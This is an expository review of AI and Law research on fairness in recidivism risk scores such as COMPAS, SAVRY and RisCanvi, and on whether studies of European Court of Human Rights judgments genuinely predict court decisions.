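# Fairness, risk scores and judgment prediction in the AI and Law research community

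## The AI and Law field and the COMPAS dispute

AI and Law is a small research field in which researchers build computer models of legal reasoning and study the use of artificial intelligence in legal work. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) first met in Boston in 1987 and then every second year, until its parent association, IAAIL, made it annual from 2025 (*ICAIL 2026*, 2025). JURIX began in 1988 as a meeting for Dutch research groups and grew into a yearly international conference. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* followed in 1992. In recent years, researchers in the field have had to deal with two kinds of statistical prediction: scores for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and programs meant to predict how a court will decide. People disagree about when such a score is fair, whether the programs really predict anything,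 and what a court may do with either.

For most of its history the field built its models by hand. Rissland, Ashley and Loui, in *AI and Law* (2003), trace this work from TAXMAN, a 1970s program that treated questions of corporate tax law as theorems to prove, through a logic program for part of the British Nationality Act, to HYPO, a program for trade secrets cases. HYPO compared a new case with precedents, drew analogies and distinctions, and produced arguments and counterarguments. Programs in this tradition had to do more than name a winner, and Rissland and colleagues wrote that a legal answer, however a program reaches it, "must be explained, justified, compared to and contrasted with alternatives". Machine learning became prominent only in the journal's third decade, according to Bench-Capon's *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022), an introduction to the journal's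 anniversary issue by one of its editors.

When people outside the field began asking for explainable and responsible AI, AI and Law researchers had some reason to feel that they had started early. Verheij (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, the presidential address to that year's ICAIL, said that the field had worked on such systems "for decades already", which is a fair description of programs like HYPO. He rejected the picture of a judge who simply applies fixed rules to given facts, because rules can conflict, legal terms are vague, and the right answer can change over time. He saw a decision as the result of a critical discussion in which people propose and test competing views of the case, and he argued that AI should work in the same way. But the COMPAS dispute was about how a tool's mistakes are distributed across thousands of people, which a good explanation of one person's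 outcome does not reveal.

The field had also worked on criminal courts before. In *Criminal Sentencing and Intelligent Decision Support*, published in a 1998 special issue of the journal on judicial uses of AI, Schild argued against expert systems that apply sentencing rules. He wanted judges to have better statistics, and thought the most acceptable program would be one that gave advice based on earlier cases. His 1995 ICAIL paper, *Intelligent computer systems for criminal sentencing*, had already described a prototype intended for testing in Israeli courts.

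### COMPAS and the Broward County data

A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire, formula or model that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool from the US company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its scores are based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from their records. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article arguing that the tool was biased against black defendants. The article also reported that Northpointe kept the calculation behind the scores secret.

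The court sees a decile score, a number from 1 to 10 that ranks the defendant's risk against a comparison group. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They matched each person to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding such things as traffic tickets and missed court hearings. For the analysis that became famous, they used 7,214 people with at least two years of records and treated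 every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

The base rate is the share of a group recorded as reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had marked as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had marked as low risk. ProPublica published the counts, so anyone can recalculate these rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
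|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

The tool had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest. Among white defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged 349 of 1,488, a rate about half as high. Mistakes in the other direction mostly favoured white defendants, since nearly half of the white reoffenders had received a low score.

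When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, leaving out medium scores, black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. In a regression that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending fixed, black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a processing error in the data that raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but hardly changed the two error rates.

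### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a report of its own disputing the analysis. Its defence was that a score means the same thing whoever receives it. The technical name for this is calibration, the property that a given score goes with the same reoffending rate in every group. On this standard COMPAS does well. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases for the *Washington Post*. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of the white and 61 percent of the black defendants went on to reoffend, and the rates were about as close at the other nine scores. A judge who reads a 7 therefore has no need to adjust it for race. (Race is not an input to the tool either, although some of the inputs, such as prior arrests, differ by race.)

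Support also came from outside the company. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administration, wrote *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* as a rejoinder to *Machine Bias*. They checked calibration with a different statistical method and also found that it held.

The AUC is also similar for both groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ProPublica calculated a closely related measure, which also takes account of how soon people reoffend, and got 0.625 for white and 0.623 for black defendants. Northpointe's own earlier study had found 0.69 and 0.67. The tool ranks people about equally well within each race, but all four figures fall between 0.60 and 0.70, which is low to moderate accuracy by a rule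 of thumb that Northpointe itself cites.

### Why both standards cannot hold

Both sides had correct numbers but disagreed about which ones a fair tool has to equalise, and no realistic tool could have satisfied both sides.

An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. In group A the base rate is 50 percent, so 500 people will reoffend; in group B it is 30 percent, so 300 will. In both groups, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend and is right about 60 percent of the people it flags.

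In group A, the tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. If those 300 make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, it must have flagged 500 people, including 200 who will not reoffend. Group A has 500 such people in total, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 percent.

In group B it catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders. By the same reasoning it flags 300 people, 120 of them by mistake. But group B has 700 people who will not reoffend, so the 120 flagged by mistake are only 17 percent of them.

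The tool does not treat members of group A more harshly, but it flags harmless people in group A at more than twice the rate of harmless people in the other group. The difference comes entirely from the base rates. When more people in a group reoffend, the tool flags more people correctly. Because a fixed share of flags are wrong, it also flags more people by mistake, and those mistakes fall on a smaller number of harmless people.

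Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this into a formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. The formula gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

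The false positive rates could be made to match, but the tool would then do worse on another measure. To raise group B's rate to 40 percent, the tool would have to flag 280 harmless people there. If it still caught 180 reoffenders, only 39 percent of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 60 percent in group A. Lowering group A's rate to 17 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct would mean catching only about 129 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

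The Broward figures fit the same pattern less neatly. The odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. That difference alone would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, but the actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the rest comes from the tool flagging 72 percent of black reoffenders and 52 percent of white ones. A slightly higher PPV for black defendants (63 percent against 59) lowers the ratio slightly.

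That last difference points to a small gap in Chouldechova's argument, which treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration. Two groups can have identical reoffending rates at every score and still differ in PPV if the flagged members of one group score mostly 9 and 10 and those of the other mostly 5 and 6. The formula is exact for PPV but only a close guide for calibration. In Broward, the two groups' PPVs were close enough for the conclusion to hold.

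These impossibility results came from statistics and computer science, not from AI and Law. Chouldechova, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently made the same observation at about the same time.

The mathematics does not settle which fairness standard should give way. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a court jails everyone the tool flags for ten days and releases everyone else, then among people who would never have reoffended, members of group A spend four days in jail on average and members of group B spend 1.7. The gap equals the difference in penalty between flagged and unflagged people multiplied by the difference in false positive rates between the groups. In the Broward data, she found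 such gaps even among people charged with misdemeanours, including those with few prior offences. Her analysis covers only uses in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, and not tools meant to steer people towards help, where a high score may be a benefit.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues side more with Northpointe. Evening out the errors could mean giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants, which they consider a clear violation of equal treatment. However, they do not think this objection justifies dismissing ProPublica's finding. If the errors fall mainly on black defendants, the solution may be to change what happens to people who are flagged, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that fewer people are jailed because of a score.

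They also raise a doubt that affects both sides. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and the data record rearrest, but courts want to know about crime. If the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, or arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference in base rates. The two groups' rearrest rates at a score of 7 are nearly equal, at 60 and 61 percent, but their rates of actual offending could then differ, and the tool would be miscalibrated for offending. ProPublica's error rates rest on the same arrests. We cannot work out the size of the distortion in Broward County from the arrest records alone.

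## When a reoffending score is fair

ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about group fairness, which requires some statistic of a tool's scores or errors to be equal between groups. Researchers at ICAIL and JURIX have since tested that idea on data from Spain, and have tried two others that compare individual defendants. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects get alike scores. A fortiori consistency requires that someone who is at least as risky as another person on every relevant factor gets at least as high a score. Most of the work on group and individual fairness came from outside AI and Law, while a fortiori consistency grew out of the field's own research on precedent.

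### Group fairness in Catalonia

SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth) is a risk assessment tool used by professionals. The professional rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, following written benchmarks. For the history of violence, for example, no earlier violent acts means low, one or two means moderate, and three or more means high. The professional also notes which of six protective factors apply, then uses their own judgment rather than a formula to give an overall rating. Researchers, however, often add up the 24 risk ratings to get a total.

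In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) asked whether machine learning could predict reoffending better than SAVRY, and whether it would be less fair. The paper won the best paper award at that year's ICAIL. The researchers, from the European Commission's research centre and a Barcelona university, used the records of 4,753 people who had finished a juvenile sentence in Catalonia in 2010. The comparison covers the 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY. The outcome was a new arrest by the end of 2015.

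| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the SAVRY risk factors | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall rating | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on SAVRY items | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Machine learning on both | 0.71 |

Most of the gain came from plain facts in the file, such as sex, nationality and the number of earlier crimes. Once a model had those, the SAVRY items added about 0.01. (Earlier reviews of SAVRY had found a typical AUC of 0.71, so the tool seems to have done worse in Catalonia than it usually does.)

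The gain came with unequal errors. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spaniards, and boys more often than girls. SAVRY's errors were more even, but both its total score and the professional's rating wrongly flagged young people from the Maghreb more often than Spaniards.

Tolan and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the base rates. In the data, 46 percent of the foreigners reoffended, compared with 32 percent of the Spaniards. The rate for young people from the Maghreb was 55 percent. A model trained to predict reoffending picks up these differences, and sex and national origin were among the inputs that mattered most to the models. SAVRY totals, by contrast, hardly differ by nationality. Foreigners scored about one point higher on average, in a sample where the highest total was 40.

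If two groups get nearly the same scores but one reoffends much more, a given score must on average go with more reoffending in that group. The SAVRY total is therefore probably miscalibrated by nationality, although the paper did not include calibration among its three fairness measures. Northpointe would have called the machine learning models fairer.

The paper gives direct evidence that deleting nationality from the inputs is not enough to make a score fair. The models trained only on SAVRY items had no data on nationality or sex, but they still wrongly flagged young people from the Maghreb too often. Other inputs vary with national origin, so a model can learn much of the same pattern without the label.

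The team also had doubts about the other remedies. A court could use a different cut-off for each group, but to even out the errors it might have to treat some high-risk people as low-risk, or put low-risk people through interventions they do not need. Developers could instead penalise a model during training for unequal results, but the model might then rate more members of a group with a high reoffending rate as low risk. Those young people would get no intervention, some would reoffend, and the data used to train the next model would make the group look worse. This last argument assumes that a high score leads to help. Where it leads to detention, as in Chouldechova's analysis, a person who wrongly gets a low score is better off.

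Like Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Tolan and colleagues have doubts about rearrest data. They also point out that years of discrimination may have produced the different base rates, and that evening out a model's errors would not repair this. They did not apply any of the remedies.

*Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021) did apply one, this time to adults. Castillo also co-wrote the SAVRY paper. Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. Professionals interview each prisoner, ideally every six months, and rate up to 43 items. A formula written by experts then converts the ratings into a low, medium or high risk. The study covered 2,027 prisoners, of whom 146 committed a violent offence within two years of release. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending, against 0.72 for RisCanvi, and 0.73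 against 0.70 for reoffending of any kind. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo were surprised that RisCanvi came so close, since nobody had optimised its formula for accuracy.

Here the disparity ran against Spanish nationals. The study measured it with a generalised false positive rate, the average probability of reoffending that a model gives to people who do not reoffend. For violent reoffending, the regression's rate was 1.64 times as high for Spaniards as for foreigners, and RisCanvi's was 1.44 times as high. The Spaniards among these prisoners also reoffended more, so in both Catalan studies the group with the higher base rate had more false alarms, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula.

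The remedy was a method Pleiss and colleagues published in 2017, which evens out one kind of error between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. It picks members of the better-treated group at random and replaces their predictions with the group's average. In the violent reoffending model, this cut the ratio from 1.64 to 1.38. Nothing changed for Spaniards, but the AUC for foreigners fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The gap narrowed because the model became much worse at distinguishing foreigners who would reoffend violently from those who would not, and gave the latter higher scores than before. In one version of the model for general reoffending, the AUC for older prisoners dropped from 0.75 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

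Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo acknowledge that other inequalities grew, but still conclude that nobody should introduce machine learning here without some correction for bias. Their results give little support for the particular correction they tested. The results are also imprecise, since foreigners made up 30 percent of the sample and reoffended less, which leaves at most about 45 foreign violent reoffenders. In later work outside the field, Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) reached similar results in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*. They tried a range of corrections on COMPAS and RisCanvi data and found that some made the disparities worse, although combinations of several methods did better.

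### Which defendants count as alike

A defendant may care less about group averages than about whether the court treated someone just like her differently. US constitutional law recognises this complaint. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, quote the Supreme Court's 1920 statement that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". But they found that the statutes and regulations on risk assessment tools do not address this kind of fairness, called individual fairness.

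One difficulty is deciding who is similarly situated. Two defendants with the same criminal record may differ in age, sex and race, and an auditor who checks a tool for individual fairness needs to know which of these differences count. Members of the same team put that question to 234 people in an online experiment, which they presented at ICAIL 2025 in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025).

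They reasoned that if a good rule for measuring similarity rates two defendants as very alike, people should find it unfair when a tool labels one low risk and the other high risk. By this reasoning, each answer of "fair" counts against the rule, and if people answer "fair" more often once they can see the defendants' race, then race does not belong in the rule.

The team scored 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland court records with a simple model that predicted rearrest for a violent offence. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories but opposite scores. One group of participants saw only the criminal histories, which gave the class and type of the current charge and the numbers of earlier arrests and convictions. Three other groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

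| Participants saw | Share of "fair" answers |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the written comments were more informative. Of the 13 that mentioned race, 11 called the scores unfair and gave race no weight. Age came up in 66 comments, and about 60 percent of these used it to defend the different scores, usually on the grounds that younger people are more likely to reoffend. When the team asked separately which inputs a tool should use, 35.5 percent accepted age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race.

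Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the comparison should take account of age and sex but ignore race. Legal and policy arguments support this conclusion, but their experiment does not, because it found no significant effect for any of the three. US courts are most suspicious of official distinctions by race, less so of those by sex, and least of those by age. Rates of violence also differ by age and sex. In some studies they differ by race too, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research that attributes this difference to disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and they argue that an audit should not build in the results of past discrimination.

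The paper's best argument is a thought experiment in which two defendants are identical except that one is black and scores high, while the other is white and scores low. Almost everyone would call that unfair. But if the auditor's rule counts race as a difference, it may rate the two as too different to compare, and the audit will miss the case. According to the paper, people could reasonably disagree about the same example with a man and a woman, or with a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

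The first row of the table shows a deeper problem. Even when they saw no demographic information, participants called 54 percent of the opposite scores fair, so by the study's own logic, most answers counted against a rule that uses criminal history alone. Perhaps the pairs were not similar enough (in the published example, one defendant has one earlier conviction and the other has two). Or perhaps many people do not mind similar defendants getting different scores, in which case a survey of their opinions is a weak guide to what individual fairness requires.

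### A fortiori consistency

The a fortiori approach requires only the direction in which each factor affects the likelihood of reoffending, not a measure of how similar two people are. The idea comes from the line of research on precedent that began with HYPO. If a judge has granted bail to one defendant, the judge should also grant it to another whose case for bail is at least as strong in every respect. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, JURIX 2024) applied this principle to the Broward County data, treating each defendant as a precedent and the COMPAS score as the decision. Its co-authors include Henry Prakken and Bart Verheij, both long-standing members of the field.

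Their example has three defendants.

| Defendant | Age | Prior offences | Sex | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 1 | Female | 5 |
| Y | 20 | 4 | Male | 8 |
| Z | 25 | 2 | Female | ? |

Youth, prior offences and being male are all associated with more reoffending. Z is younger than X and has more priors, and both are women, so Z should score at least as high as X, who scored 5. Y is younger than Z, has more priors and is a man, so Z should score no higher than Y, who scored 8. Any score from 5 to 8 is therefore acceptable for Z. A score of 4 would contradict X's, and both women would count as inconsistent. The consistency of a dataset is the share of people in it whose scores contradict nobody else's.

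The team compared the scores of 11,671 people on five factors: age, age at first arrest, sex, prior offences and whether the person had a partner. COMPAS first calculates a raw score and then converts it to a decile score. The share of people who were consistent was between 0 and 1 percent for the raw scores and at most 2 percent for the decile scores. COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, which it works out mainly from its own risk scores. For the supervision levels, consistency was 84 percent when the team used the raw risk scores as factors and 100 percent when they used the decile scores.

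Van Woerkom and colleagues think the figures are low because the data lack some of the inputs COMPAS uses, such as drug problems, and they do not blame the tool itself. Suppose Z does get a 4, but X has a serious drug problem and Z a milder one. Z is then no longer at least as risky as X on every factor, so the contradiction disappears.

A theorem that van Woerkom presented at ICAIL 2025 and included in his dissertation makes the explanation easier to test. Van Woerkom (2025) proves in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that a generalised linear model, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, is always 100 percent consistent. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that only rises or only falls. If one person is at least as risky as another on every input, every term in her sum is at least as large, and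 so is her score. Northpointe has said that the COMPAS risk scores come from regression models, so their consistency should be 100 percent when all the inputs are available.

Van Woerkom repeated the test with a fuller dataset compiled by other researchers, using between 8 and 13 inputs for each score. Adding an input can never lower consistency, because it leaves fewer pairs in which one person is at least as risky on every input. Yet consistency was 0 percent for all three raw scores. The dataset still lacks some inputs, so missing inputs may explain the inconsistency, but this test did not support that explanation. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have argued that COMPAS scores do not depend linearly on age, which the company disputes.

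The measure is also very sensitive to unusual people. In another chapter, van Woerkom checked whether reoffending itself followed the a fortiori pattern in 5,873 Broward cases, and only 8 percent were consistent. Most of the inconsistency came from two people, a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did. Together, their cases contradicted 4,061 others. A few odd scores or mistakes in the data could distort the COMPAS results in the same way. ProPublica's matching errors alone may have given a few hundred defendants somebody else's history.

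High consistency, however, would not prove much, because van Woerkom's theorem shows that every logistic regression passes the test. That includes the one that wrongly flagged foreigners in Catalonia, as long as nationality counts as a factor.

### The trouble with the decile scores

Switching from raw to decile scores raised consistency for the supervision levels from 84 to 100 percent. Under Van Woerkom's second theorem, this should not have happened, because sorting inputs into coarser groups can never raise consistency. If two people's raw scores of 0.11 and 0.14 both become an 8, they tie on that factor, and their outcomes can conflict in more ways.

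The cause was the conversion from raw scores to decile scores. One man in the data has a raw score of 0.14 and a decile score of 7, while another has a lower raw score (0.11) but a higher decile score (8). For general reoffending, only 6 percent of the decile scores matched the conversion table in the tool's own manual. The 2024 paper called this an error in the dataset that earlier studies had overlooked, but did not determine what caused it.

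By 2025 van Woerkom had a better explanation, which is that the county's decile scores seem to be based on several comparison groups rather than one. To reconstruct the groups, he linked any two people whose conversions contradicted each other and had an algorithm sort everyone into as few groups as possible without putting linked people together. It found three groups for general reoffending. More than 99.5 percent of the people in two of them were men, although the algorithm had no information about sex, so van Woerkom thinks it likely that the company used separate comparison groups for men and women. Separate groups for each sex cannot explain all the contradictions, however, because the two people with scores of 0.11 and 0.14 were both men.

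The difference affects any analysis that pools the decile scores. On the reconstructed scales, a raw score of −0.70 becomes a 5 in one group and a 3 or a 4 in the others, and only the 5 reaches ProPublica's cut-off. ProPublica's published error rates still describe the scores that the court saw, whichever scale produced them. But those error rates, and the calibration checks in COMPAS's defence that pooled the same deciles, are less reliable evidence about the underlying model.

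Van Woerkom and colleagues also write that the consensus in the literature is that ProPublica's analysis was flawed. They cite one paper for this, *Algorithmic fairness through group parities?* (Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor, 2022), which traces failures of group parity to differing base rates, much as Chouldechova did. Farayola and colleagues, however, cite ProPublica as having shown that COMPAS systematically overestimates the risk of black defendants.

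Both descriptions go too far. The critics mainly object to ProPublica's choice of standard, and there is no consensus on that choice. But "overestimates" is also misleading, because the decile scores are closely calibrated by race.

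## Whether judgment prediction studies predict judgments

A reoffending score is a forecast, because the tool produces it before anyone knows what the defendant will do. But researchers who set out to predict court judgments have usually taken judgments that a court has already published, removed the result, and trained a program to infer it from the rest of the text.

### Human rights judgments

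The study that newspapers covered came from outside the AI and Law community. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases from that court, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Of these, 250 concerned Article 3 (torture and inhuman or degrading treatment), 80 concerned Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 concerned Article 8 (private and family life). For each article, the Court had found a violation in exactly half the cases, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

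The Court's judgments have fixed sections for the procedure, the circumstances of the case, the relevant law, the legal argument and the ruling. The team removed the ruling and, in the other sections, counted the 2,000 most common words and phrases of up to four words. They also grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics". A standard classifier, the support vector machine, then gave each phrase or topic a weight, positive if it pointed towards a violation and negative if it pointed away from one. The team trained the classifier on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until it had tested the classifier on every case.

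The circumstances section alone gave an average accuracy of 76 percent, and the legal argument gave 62 percent. The best combination, circumstances plus topics, reached 79 percent.

*AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), an announcement on the news site Phys.org, included that last figure and quoted the researchers as saying that they did not see AI replacing judges. Press coverage was less careful, and the *Independent*'s story had "AI judge" in its web address. Medvedeva (2024) still used that story as an illustration in her talk *Legal technologies and their (potential) impact on legal practice*.

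Aletras and colleagues also found that the circumstances of a case predicted the result better than the legal argument did. They tentatively took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The evidence is weak, because 360 of the 584 cases had no legal argument section, and a classifier cannot learn much from text that is missing from most of its cases. They explain that these 360 cases were inadmissible, and so count as non-violations. But only 292 cases were non-violations, so at least 68 cases with a violation must have lacked the section too.

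Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, brought this line of work into the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. They could not reproduce the earlier results, because they did not know which cases the first team had used, and the same methods consistently gave them lower scores. They also noticed that the legal argument sometimes gives the result away. One judgment, for example, states there that the Court "has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". They therefore left that section out. (The leak cannot explain most of the 2016 result, since the circumstances alone had given 76 percent.)

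Their own classifier, of the same simple kind, averaged 75 percent accuracy over nine articles of the Convention, ranging from 61 percent for freedom of expression to 83 percent for the right to an effective remedy. For Articles 3, 6 and 8, which had the most data, they also trained the classifier on older cases and tested it on newer ones, the way a real forecasting tool would be used.

| Training cases | Test cases | Average accuracy |
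|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | All years mixed | 77% |
| All years mixed, smaller training set | All years mixed | 76% |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 68% |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 66% |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 58% |

The second row uses as many training cases as the third and fourth, so a lack of data does not explain the drop of 8 to 10 points. It may partly explain the results in the last row, where the training set for Article 3 shrank from 356 cases to 112. Accuracy for Article 8 in that row was 46 percent, which on 56 test cases is no different from guessing.

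In another experiment, the classifier was given only the judges' surnames and was right 65 percent of the time. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling concluded that the judges influence the decision to a large extent, but the result does not show this. The judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames indicate which country the complaint is against and roughly when the Court heard it. If the Court finds violations more often against some countries than others, the classifier could do well even if every judge would have voted the same way. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki, for instance, sat on 38 cases in which the Court found no violation of Article 13 and only 6 in which it found one, which may be partly because the Court found such violations less often in cases against Poland.

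None of these percentages is the success rate a user would see, because the researchers balanced the data. In the full collection, 1,230 cases involved a violation of Article 13 and 170 did not, so someone who always answered "violation" would be right 88 percent of the time.

### Facts written after the decision

A more basic objection concerns the text given to the classifiers. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains that the facts section of a judgment is itself the product of the court's decisions. Before a hearing there is often no agreed account of the facts. Each side tells its own story and adjusts it in reply to the other, and witnesses may say something new in court. The court then decides which version to accept and which facts matter under the legal rules it means to apply.

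A court's summary of the facts may reflect its decision. In a case about an overcrowded prison, for example, the judges may spend a whole paragraph on the size of the cell if they have concluded that the conditions were inhuman, and half a sentence if they have not. A program trained on many such judgments can learn these patterns of emphasis, so its accuracy partly measures how well the court's summary fits its conclusion. Even if the summary contained no such traces, a lawyer could not use the program to advise a client, because the text it needs is not available until the court has issued its judgment.

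A reviewer with a legal background made this objection before the 2016 study appeared. In the peer-review record that PeerJ published as *Review History*, the reviewer called it "dangerously naive" to treat the facts section as an objective record. Aletras and colleagues conceded in reply that the Court might word the facts to fit its preferred outcome. They had used judgments because they had no access to the original applications or the parties' briefs, and they defended the circumstances section as a rough substitute for those documents.

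They argued that the Court has little power to establish facts itself and mostly relies on the accounts of national courts. The reviewer answered that a predictive model should then use the national courts' accounts as input. They also argued that the Court is unlikely to leave out crucial events because it has to appear neutral, and that the parties usually agree on the facts and dispute only their legal significance. But the objection holds even if the Court is unbiased and the facts are undisputed because, as the reviewer pointed out, people who know the legal conclusion will quite reasonably give more space to the facts that bear on it.

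Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling at first offered their own defence, that the facts are available years before the judgment and do not change. For about 15 to 20 percent of applications, the Court publishes a summary of the applicant's account, with questions for the government, long before it decides. The three researchers and two new colleagues used these summaries a year later to test the stand-in argument directly.

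In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) paired each early summary with the facts section from the Court's final decision in the same case. They trained the same models separately on each kind of text to classify cases by whether the Court found any violation. The test cases always came from a later year than the training cases. The table gives F-scores, which combine how often a model's labels are right with the share of cases of each outcome it finds (1 is perfect). H-BERT is a neural language model.

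| Test year | Final facts, support vector machine | Final facts, H-BERT | Early summary, support vector machine | Early summary, H-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

From 2016 to 2019, both models did much better on the final text than on the early summaries. The more advanced model gained a lot from the final text and almost nothing from the summaries. In 2020 the gap disappeared because scores on the final text fell sharply. The team checked case length, vocabulary and the countries involved, but found no explanation.

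The gap reflects other differences besides hindsight. The final facts are slightly longer, although cutting them to the length of the summaries made little difference to the support vector machine's results. A bigger problem is that the early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final version also draws on the government's. The non-violation group also includes applications that the Court rejected as inadmissible on the merits, and a model might have learned to recognise that kind of document. Whichever of these matters most, the final facts were a poor substitute for what was available earlier, although Aletras and colleagues had asked readers to assume that they could stand in for it.

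The forecasts themselves look even weaker beside a simple baseline. In 2019, the three models that the team tested on early summaries were right in 61 to 67 percent of cases, but 58 percent of the test cases were violations anyway. In 2020 they were right in 60 to 65 percent, and someone who always answered "violation" would have scored 67. (The team had trained the models on equal numbers of each outcome, so the models had no way of learning that violations are more common.)

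### Three tasks with one name

Computer scientists often use "predict" for any task in which a program assigns a label it has not seen, while lawyers use it to mean saying what will happen. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate the two meanings by dividing the research into outcome identification, outcome-based categorisation and outcome forecasting.

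The case of Arki against Hungary shows the difference. In June 2014 the Court sent the Hungarian government a summary of the complaint and asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. A program forecasts the outcome if it uses this summary, before the Court has ruled, to predict whether the Court will find a violation. A program identifies the outcome if it searches the published judgment for the sentence announcing the result. It categorises the judgment if researchers delete that sentence and the program works out the result from the remaining text.

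Identification is useful for building databases of case law. Categorisation can help researchers find out which facts tend to go with which results, although Medvedeva and colleagues note that the label itself has no practical use when the outcome is already known. By this standard, the 2016 and 2020 studies were both categorisation. This includes the 2020 experiment that trained on old cases and tested on new ones, because the new cases were also finished judgments.

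Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions, 78 of them on Chinese courts and at least 27 on the European Court of Human Rights. Only 12 papers, about 7 percent, forecast decisions from data available before the judgment. Another three might have done so, but their data were private.

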